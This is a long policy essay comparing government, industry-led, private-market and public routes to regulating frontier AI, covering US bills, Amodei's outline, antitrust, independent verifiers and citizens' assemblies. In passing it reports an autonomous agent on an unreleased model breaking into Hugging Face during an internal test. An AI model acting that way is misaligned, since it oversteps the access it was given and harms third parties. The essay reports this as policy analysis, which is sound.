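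If models need approval before release, the regulator must judge each one quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that such a system is only as strong as the agency running it, which would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute thinks government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports a more basic objection from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project. They argue that case-by-case approval will fail because nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a model might become.

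A check at release also comes too late to prevent some accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an internal test. Two congressmen responded within days by proposing the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents inside structured tests, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). As drafted, it might therefore not have applied to the Hugging Face breach.

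The power to halt training requires the most foresight, because the regulator has to act before the model is finished. How much the regulator must know depends on who bears the burden of proof. The original FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would have let the commerce secretary suspend development that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under that test, the government has to show that disaster is close. Amodei would let regulators stop a model above certain capability thresholds if adequate safety assurances are missing, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026). The developer then has to produce the evidence. That seems the better design, because most regulators will know less than the companies they regulate.

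### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

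| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use |
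| Status, 4 December 2026 | Revised version of a July bill, not law | New bill, not law | Discussion draft, not law |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of these bills. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. In the game, liability works like a fine that grows with the damage, although a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. The Act is also the first of the bills to deal directly with the pace of development. CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt almost at once. The bill's main weakness is that most other measures would start only after 18 months, by which time developers may have released several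 more generations of models.

The FRONTIER Act has changed most. Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced it in July with a clause that would have barred states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. The Foundation for American Innovation supported the bill and noted that states would generally have kept their authority over how people deploy and use AI. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had already examined the broader draft behind the bill in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revision that would override only weaker state laws. A week later, Broadband Breakfast reported that the text had still not appeared. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision.

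As the dispute shows, the general case for governments taking the lead leaves open which government should do so. The choice matters because a weak national law can displace strong local ones.

None of the three bills is likely to pass before the new Congress meets in January, when unpassed bills lapse. Democrats will hold both chambers, but Lau and colleagues put them at 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes that most legislation needs there. They would also need many Republican votes to override a veto by President Trump, who in September called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". The SAFE AI Act's one Republican sponsor is therefore more important than she might seem.

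### Calls from inside the industry

Some of the people asking for government action work for the companies it would restrain. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. The number of signatories soon passed 1,200. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them.

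The statement's signatories argue that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own, which is the same trap as in the game. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask for a slowdown at the time. That limited request probably helped persuade so many senior people to sign.

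Amodei went further in September, when he called for slower progress, and on 30 November he published an outline for a law. It would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI sets out its five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
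3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators would block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. The agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggests no figures.

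The fourth part is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei still rejects a general pause because he thinks that AI has large benefits, that careful companies can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

That week, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also asked for shared limits on superintelligence so that cautious laboratories would not fall behind, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The companies had already signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September.

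Some critics consider the outline much too mild. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety charity, said nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until federal rules exist.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, thinks the companies want regulation because it would protect them. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) repeats the accusation with approval. In August 2026 Sacks compared testing before release to queuing for a driving licence at an American licensing office, and predicted that the delays would let China win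 the race.

He was more specific in his reply to Amodei's outline, arguing that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a large laboratory with a single family of models can absorb. He said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. His point about fixed costs is sound as arithmetic. A compliance bill of $20 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but it would bankrupt a startup with $15 million in the bank.

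Amodei's answer is to exempt small companies, and most of the bills' drafters seem to agree. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply only to systems that cost over $100 million to train, and to operators that earned at least $500 million from them the year before. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the original FRONTIER Act would have put the lightest duties on companies that only use other people's AI tools. Thresholds like these answer most of the complaint about startups. They do less for challengers about to reach them, which are the companies an established laboratory has most reason to fear.

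VandeHei and Allen mention another reply, that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards. This may well be true, but it is in tension with the first reply, because exempting more small models from the law weakens Sacks's objection but leaves more of this danger in place.

Sacks has also asked why the companies need Washington's permission to slow down, and *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) takes up his argument. One answer is that a developer in the game falls from 40 to 20 if it starts testing while its rival keeps skipping, so it can sincerely want a rule that it would not follow alone. This answer has limits, because real companies can take some precautions without a law, as Anthropic did when it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

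Sacks expects rules so heavy that only the largest companies survive them. Critics on the left and in the safety movement fear a different kind of capture, in which the rules are so light that they barely affect those companies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Westover and Sheffield worry that companies would continue dangerous practices with official approval.

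### Telling a sincere request from a self-serving one

What a company offers to give up is a better test of its motives than whether it would profit from a rule. In the game, the threat of a fine leaves both developers and the public better off. A self-serving proposal would typically replace strict state laws with a weaker federal one, protect compliant companies from lawsuits, or put most of the cost on rivals. Amodei's outline does none of these openly. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he says that obeying it should not shield a company from liability.

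A company's conduct before a law exists is harder to interpret. Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of 14 days, far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to impose. This may be hypocrisy, but a sincere company with less cautious rivals would also do less on its own than it would accept from a law that bound everyone.

Lobbying is the most revealing evidence, because it concerns legal text and the company has to choose where to use its influence. Anthropic's lobbying record is much worse than its essays. In a post on X on 30 November, which Common Dreams reproduced, Bullock wrote that the company had supported exactly one federal bill. It was an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. That is close to the opposite of what Amodei proposed a month later. Bullock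 believes the company now calls its support a mistake, and he finds this implausible. Amodei has since promised to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic publicly backs it. The SAFE AI Act is already close to such a bill, with embedded evaluators, limits on pace and liability for developers.

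## The case for companies and private regulators writing the rules

Two of the three bills in Congress would leave model testing to private organisations overseen by a government agency. Some people would also let private bodies write the detailed rules, and they propose three different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who writes the detailed rules | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Companies, alone or through an association | Nothing beyond its ordinary laws |
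| Supervised private regulator | One body that the industry pays for | Makes membership compulsory, approves the rules and hears appeals |
| Regulatory market | Several private regulators that compete for clients | Sets the results they must achieve, licenses them and makes companies hire one |

### What companies know and how fast they can move

Developers hold most of the information that a good rule needs, including which safeguards failed in internal tests and what they plan to release next. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe a "technical deficit" on the government's side. Legislators can demand that AI be safe, but they struggle to turn the demand into a test that an engineer could run. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

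Private rules can also change in weeks. A company that discovers a new way to trick its model can rewrite its testing policy almost at once, while a legislature may need a year to amend a statute. And a company can apply one policy in every country where it sells, without waiting for a treaty. Hadfield and Clark recount that governments began trying to harmonise their medical device rules in 1992 and still had no common regime twenty years later.

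Governments can produce technical rules too. By 2024 China's standards authority had turned a 2023 regulation on generative AI into numerical tests. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and at most 5 per cent of those it should answer. Nobody yet knows how much these tests improve the models. Companies' speed can also be a drawback, because a company that can tighten a policy in a week can loosen it just as quickly.

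Hadfield and Clark object to leaving rules with industry mainly because many rules involve choices about values, a problem they call a "democratic deficit". The Franklin Institute, a private body, did not need a vote to write safety standards for steam boilers in 1836, because everyone agreed that riverboat explosions should be prevented. But people disagree about how much innovation to give up for safety, or what counts as fair treatment by an algorithm.

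### The Frontier Model Forum

Industries have regulated themselves well when every firm gained from the rule. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, give the example of American railways, which standardized time zones, track gauges and signals through a private association. But these were coordination standards, and most safety tests are not, so the railways' success is weak evidence that AI companies could regulate themselves well.

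The Frontier Model Forum is the AI industry's nearest equivalent. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It publishes guidance on testing and safety frameworks, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Companies are better placed than anyone else to share this information. A developer that learns how attackers defeat its safeguards can warn its rivals the same day, and it benefits from their warnings.

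The Forum has no legal power to fine a member or stop a release, and a developer that dislikes its guidance can leave. Its usefulness beyond information-sharing depends on whether companies keep promises that nobody enforces. Hadfield and Freedman add that voluntary schemes can weaken political support for binding law by giving the appearance of accountability.

### What competition law lets rivals agree

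An association strong enough to make every member slow down might break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow its own work for any reason, but an agreement among rivals to slow down together resembles a cartel's agreement to cut output.

Four subscribers made this argument on 18 September 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, reports their claim that an illegal pact to slow development would make paid subscriptions less valuable. According to the complaint, most of the coordination took place on 12 September. On that day Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google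 DeepMind publicly agreed. The complaint also cites the employees' July statement on pacing. The plaintiffs object to "collective restraint" but not to each company slowing down separately.

American courts generally want evidence of an agreement, and four executives who praise the same idea in public may simply share an opinion. If the plaintiffs can prove an agreement, however, safety may be a poor defence. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' association defended its ban on members bidding against each other on price by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence and said that arguments against competition itself should go to Congress.

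Amodei had anticipated the problem. He asked the government to mediate talks between the labs, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. According to the Los Angeles Times (2026), Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting. Both could be right, depending on what the labs discuss. Engineers do little to limit what customers can buy when they share methods for detecting deception in models. But an agreement between executives on when to train the next model would limit it directly, and they would be unwise to attempt one without legal protection.

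Companies may have some protection from antitrust suits without a new law. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) pointed to section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against such suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. LawAI thought this defence could cover shared safety standards, and even an agreed pace for larger training runs. When LawAI wrote, the Act was due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it.

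Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI developer Cohere, opposes a waiver. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (2026), he calls the large laboratories a cartel and compares them to the European car makers that lobbied for a sweeping exemption in 1985. The car makers argued that they needed to control who sold and serviced their cars because the machines were complex and safety-critical. Gomez has a commercial interest in the outcome, as do the companies that want to talk. A statute would avoid the dispute, because frontier developers would not need to agree on anything if Congress made them all wait, for example, 60 days between models.

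### A private regulator under public supervision

For decades, the United States has combined private regulation of stockbrokers with government oversight. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body, regulates thousands of brokerage firms. It writes rules of conduct, examines its members and can fine or expel them, and the industry pays for most of this. Firms that deal with the public generally have to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

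The strongest argument for copying FINRA is that it combines the industry's money and knowledge with the force of law. Unlike a member of the Frontier Model Forum, a broker can't leave and carry on as before. Courts have also held that close supervision by the SEC can protect industry-written rules from antitrust suits. The SEC can review a rule drafted by insiders, which is easier than drafting one from scratch.

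The comparison has a weakness because the AI industry has so few leading firms. FINRA has thousands of members, so it depends little on any one broker. An AI regulator might get a fifth of its budget and much of its expertise from each of the five or so frontier laboratories, and would find it hard to expel one. Even FINRA has missed serious wrongdoing. In 2009 a committee of its own board found that its examiners had missed several chances to investigate Allen Stanford, who ran a multibillion-dollar fraud.

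### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark would replace the single industry body with several private regulators that compete. They first set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). It has five steps:

1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators, which can be companies or non-profits, apply for a licence and show that their methods achieve the result.
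3. The government requires every developer to hire a licensed regulator. Developers can choose between them and switch.
4. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, tests the developer's systems and penalises violations.
5. The government audits the private regulators, and suspends or withdraws the licences of those that fail.

The private regulators are supposed to compete on price and efficiency but not on strictness, because they must all meet the government's target. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit will draw investors and engineers into building better testing tools, because they doubt governments can build them themselves.

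They use biological weapons as an example. The government would set a date by which developers of frontier models must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would then judge applicants for licences against a general principle: their tests must give high confidence that a model can't help people outside governments make certain dangerous toxins, even when skilled attackers try to get round its safeguards. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence, and would make the principle more precise as they learned from the first applicants. They would therefore have considerable power over how much risk is acceptable, so the arrangement reduces the democratic deficit but doesn't remove it.

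A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries. Suppose one regulator checks facial recognition systems by auditing the training data and another by auditing the results. Canada and Japan might accept both methods, while the United Arab Emirates accepts only the second. A developer that hired the second regulator could sell in all three countries without the countries agreeing on a common rule. This seems to be the proposal's most distinctive advantage, since countries that distrust each other could still license the same regulator.

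Hadfield and Clark admit that the market for private regulators may be too small where only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. They also suggest that a government might supervise five or ten private regulators more easily than 1,000 companies. That advantage disappears when there are only five frontier laboratories to supervise. Private regulation therefore suits the many businesses that use AI in hiring or banking better than it suits the developers of the most powerful models.

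### Why a developer might pick the laxest verifier

Developers have an incentive to choose the most lenient private regulator. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strict regulator costs a developer $20 million in fees and delay, and a lax one costs $5 million. Choosing the lax one saves $15 million, but the government might notice and withdraw that regulator's licence. This would cancel the regulator's approvals and take the developer's model off the market until someone else had tested it.

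If the chance of this is q and the developer's loss is L, the developer will choose the strict verifier only if q × L is more than 15. This assumes the strict verifier is never at risk.

| Chance that the lax verifier loses its licence | Loss needed before the developer chooses the strict one |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 30 |
| 25% | More than 60 |
| 10% | More than 150 |
| 5% | More than 300 |

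For a large developer, the main drawback of a strict verifier is likely to be delay, so it may be simpler to count in days. If the strict verifier takes two weeks longer and the chance of withdrawal is one in four, a withdrawal would have to keep the model off the market for more than 56 days to justify the extra two weeks.

If the developer can keep selling while it moves to another verifier after a withdrawal, L is close to zero and the developer has little reason to avoid lax verifiers. Hadfield and Clark want switching to be easy so that verifiers compete. A government could allow easy switching in normal times and still cancel the approvals issued by a verifier that loses its licence. But officials may hesitate to shut down a model that millions of people use at work, and if developers expect this, q falls.

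If the verifier can make an extra 4 a year in profit by being lax, and its licence is worth 40 in future profits, it will stay strict only if being lax carries a yearly chance of losing the licence above 10 per cent.

Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, show what happens when that chance is close to zero. Gomez recounts that the SEC gave three of them official status in 1975 without publishing criteria for others to qualify, and that there were still only three 25 years later. The companies that issued bonds paid for the grades. Hadfield and Clark add that the agencies were protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. The agencies gave their top grade to securities built from risky mortgages, and the collapse of those securities helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Hadfield and Clark also cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes,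 which happened after government inspectors had repeatedly reported failings in the aviation regulator's oversight.

Lax AI verifiers could be harder to catch than lax rating agencies, because the worst AI outcomes are so rare. Suppose a lax verifier lets the yearly chance of a disaster rise from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent. There would still be a 95 per cent chance of five years without a disaster, and the verifier's record would then look as good as a strict one's. The government therefore can't wait for results and has to test the verifiers directly, for example by giving them an AI model with a hidden fault and seeing whether they find it. That takes government experts, which Hadfield and Clark concede their proposal would still need.

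*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a game-theory model to study how a government should pay private verifiers to stay strict. Each verifier decides whether to invest in good detection, and developers see its choice before they decide how careful to be. A flat payment does not work if officials can't tell good verifiers from bad ones, since both collect it. A bounty for each unsafe developer caught also fails, because developers behave well when they face a good verifier, which then catches nobody and can't recover its costs. Bova and colleagues recommend paying verifiers unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. In their model, a market run this way balances safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation does, but only if the government watches closely enough to discover what the verifiers missed.

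### Independent verification organisations in law

American legislators have taken up a version of the idea called independent verification organisations, or IVOs. These are private bodies that a government approves to assess AI systems. Fathom, the organisation Andrew Freedman runs, sponsored the best-known bill, California's SB 813.

| Proposal | Effect on developers | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, March 2025 version | Immunity from civil lawsuits over AI that an approved private body had certified | Legislators rewrote it |
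| Ohio HB 628 | Courts would presume that the developer of a verified system is not liable, unless the plaintiff shows otherwise | Still in a House committee in May 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly outside audits for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Legislature passed it in spring 2026, and the governor signalled he would sign |
| Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Checks by a licensed IVO twice a year for large frontier developers | Led to the FRONTIER Act, not law |
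| California SB 813, final version | No duty to hire an IVO, but a court may take an audit into account | Law since 9 September 2026 |

SB 813 offered developers less legal protection as it advanced. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the original offer of immunity. That offer would have repeated a mistake made with the rating agencies, because even a lax certificate would have protected a developer from lawsuits by the people it harmed. In the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Ohio's bill falls between these two versions. According to the Ohio Legislature, it would let the state's attorney general revoke licences.

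California also found it hard to require audits at all. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists several earlier AI bills that lost their audit requirements in the legislature. Business groups had objected that the AI auditing profession hardly existed and had no common standards or way to discipline bad auditors. SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, are meant to create that profession first. Auditors will have to register, and Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that an executive order brought the deadline for IVO criteria forward to May 2027. OpenAI supported both laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime while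 national and international standards were still developing.

Under SB 813, an IVO can charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The IVO still has a reason to please the company, because it may want to be hired again. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests models for the large developers, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

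In November 2026 an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom, whose members included Hadfield, recommended a much stronger system. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and release. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the panel also asked California to license IVOs and to consider having officials assign them to developers. Assignment would deal with the problem in the worked example, because developers could no longer choose a lax verifier. It would also remove most of the competition that regulatory markets rely on to produce better tests. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for frontier models, since five customers were never likely to support much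 competition.

### Insurers as rule-makers

An insurer can impose safety rules without a licence from anyone, by charging higher premiums to companies that ignore the rules or refusing to insure those companies. Fire insurers helped found the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. Its codes now have legal force because, as Hadfield and Freedman note, state fire marshals adopt them.

Insurers could also make strict verifiers more attractive, because they lose money when a lax one misses something. In the worked example, the lax verifier saved a developer $15 million. Suppose the strict one would cut the yearly chance of a $750 million claim from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The insurer's expected claims would fall by 2 per cent of $750 million, or $15 million a year. It could offer the developer a discount of that amount, which would cancel the saving from using the lax verifier.

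Insurance works as private regulation only if courts would make the developer pay for the harm. Hadfield and Freedman point out that insurers can't price the risk until they know who is legally liable. In *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, LawAI recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses and strict liability for some AI harms, so that the injured person would not have to prove carelessness. No insurer could cover the largest catastrophes, so LawAI would also expand punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Insurers are therefore likely to be most useful against fairly common losses such as hacking claims, where they can learn from experience. They have no similar record of claims to help them price the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic.

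## The case for the public and civil society setting the limits

A private verifier or an insurer still needs someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. Supporters of public control want the people who would suffer the harm to set that limit. Experts would then work out how developers can stay within it, and officials would enforce it.

At present, developers mostly set their own limits. In an interview published in October 2026, Sam Altman said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected him to make that trade. She has a similar complaint about the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, an industry body modeled on FINRA that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building. It would coordinate testing and incident reporting, but no public agency would supervise it as the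 SEC supervises FINRA.

The objection to Altman's view is that people haven't consented to the risk, even if he may well be right that the benefits are worth some harm. A climber can accept a one in 1,000 chance of dying on a mountain, but can't accept it on behalf of the people in the valley below. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made the same point in July 2026 when he described AI as an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent" (Geo News, *UN chief says world must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future*, 2026). Consent has to be collective, because nobody can ask eight billion people one by one, and if everyone had to agree, a single refusal would block every model.

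Britain has done something like this for nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended in 1987 that the safety regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, and thought they should be based on public opinion. The regulator settled on an upper limit of a one in 10,000 chance of death each year for people living near any large industrial plant. Engineers can work towards a number like that because they can estimate how often a pump or a valve fails. Nobody can yet calculate the yearly chance that a particular AI model will help someone start an epidemic. A regulator couldn't check a numerical limit on that risk, so a public limit on AI would probably have to be a prohibition, or a condition such as outside testing before release.

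### Four routes to a public limit

Apart from joint drafting of the kind Europe has tried, people outside government and industry have four main ways to influence the limits.

| Route | Who takes part | Who has to obey the result |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign for prohibitions | Organised groups and prominent supporters | Nobody, until governments adopt it |
| Citizens' deliberation | A small group that mirrors the population | Usually nobody |
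| Direct vote | Every voter in the area | Often the local authority |
| Lawsuit | People who say they have suffered harm | The losing party |

### Campaigning for red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which two non-profits launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it. Its examples include bans on giving AI systems the authority to launch nuclear weapons and on systems that copy or improve themselves without human permission.

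These are only examples, because the organisers don't endorse any particular list. They leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats, which makes the call easier to sign but hands the hardest part of the decision back to experts and officials. Campaigners against land mines, by contrast, could name what they wanted to ban. Still, the organisers report that participants at six workshops in five countries kept raising the same six dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children.

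Several officials have since made similar calls. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants agreed red lines and thinks a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI. In September 2026, Finland and Norway called for mandatory testing before release and asked countries to explore creating an international institution to set standards. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) names 18 other countries whose leaders or senior officials endorsed the call, but the United States and China are not among them. The campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline. Guterres was still asking for safeguards in late November and gave governments another year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a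 year* (2026).

### Asking a small group to decide for the rest

A citizens' assembly resembles a jury. Organisers choose members by lot and adjust the group to match the population. They then give the members evidence and time to discuss it before asking for a decision.

Collective Constitutional AI, an early AI exercise, used part of this method. Anthropic ran it in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to find out whether the public could write a chatbot's constitution, the list of principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. A survey company recruited about 1,000 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, and screened for people with some familiarity with AI. On a website, participants could help pick rules for a chatbot by voting on other people's statements or adding their own, but they couldn't talk to one another. They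 contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The organisers kept the statements that both main opinion groups broadly supported. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. The public's version put more weight on impartial answers and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Participants split over whether a chatbot should put individual liberty before the common good.

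Anthropic then trained a model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics, and people rated them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test that covered nine social categories. Anthropic had no obligation to adopt the result. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of Claude 3.

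The exercise showed that ordinary people can write principles that work in training. But the organisers asked only how a chatbot should behave, not whether Anthropic should build more powerful models or what chance of disaster would be too high.

Later exercises added discussion among participants. In a forum that Meta held with Stanford University in October 2023, about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read briefing papers, talked in small online groups and questioned experts about how chatbots should behave. They answered the same survey before and after, so the researchers could see which views changed. In 2024 the Belgian government invited 60 residents, chosen by lot, to spend three weekends working out how the European Union should handle AI. Neither Meta nor the EU had to follow the advice.

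Ireland's assembly on abortion had far more effect. In 2017 its 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban. The recommendation was not binding, but it led parliament to call a binding referendum, and in 2018 about 66 per cent of voters agreed to repeal the ban. None of these three AI exercises led to a public vote.

### Voting on data centres

Americans have voted directly on one part of the AI industry. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states considered 41 measures to limit the building of data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres in nearly all of them, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. The result fits an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey from February and March, in which 49 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21 per cent supported them.

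These votes gave residents more power than any of the consultations on chatbots did. But opponents of data centres mostly complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so the results are weak evidence of how much danger voters would accept from the models. A developer can also build in the next county. Local votes may slow the industry's growth if enough places refuse, but they cannot make a company test a model for deception.

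### Going to court

People who say AI has harmed them can sue without waiting for a legislature, as climate campaigners have done. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. CIVICUS's *Without legal requirements, safeguards depend largely on each company's policies* (2026) explains that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier without telling the police. The company now faces 38 lawsuits in a US federal court, including one from the provincial government. The plaintiffs allege that company leaders overruled staff who had recommended a warning. OpenAI says that the activity did not meet its threshold for contacting police at the time, but that it would report the same activity today.

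A court could decide in such a case how much evidence of danger obliges a company to act, which is the kind of limit that supporters of public control want outsiders to set. Lawsuits can also uncover facts. British Columbia, for example, obtained the shooter's chat logs only by suing.

But a court hears mainly from the two sides in a case. Caio Machado of The Future Society, one of the two groups behind the red lines campaign, told CIVICUS that a broad duty to report could lead companies to send police the conversations of people who are writing fiction or describing a fear. The threshold for reporting affects those users too, but they are not parties to the case. Lawsuits also usually begin after the harm, so they suit repeated failures better than a single catastrophe.

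### What the polls can and can't show

Americans are more worried than hopeful about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that asked different questions and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. In one, 52 per cent said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and 9 per cent were more excited. The concerned share was 37 per cent in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Roser used only surveys with random samples because polls that anyone can join may be badly wrong. In one such open poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3 per cent when Pew put the question to a random sample.

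Americans' answers about the speed of AI development are fairly stable. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow. Pew had asked a similar question in February, with "not sure" as an extra option. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63 per cent for too quickly, 19 per cent for about right, 2 per cent for too slowly and 16 per cent for not sure. The extra option seems to have drawn people who would otherwise have said the pace was about right or too slow.

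Support for a pause depends much more on the question asked. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63 per cent favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. In a Politico poll reported in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, 48 per cent favoured pausing more advanced models and 31 per cent preferred to continue.

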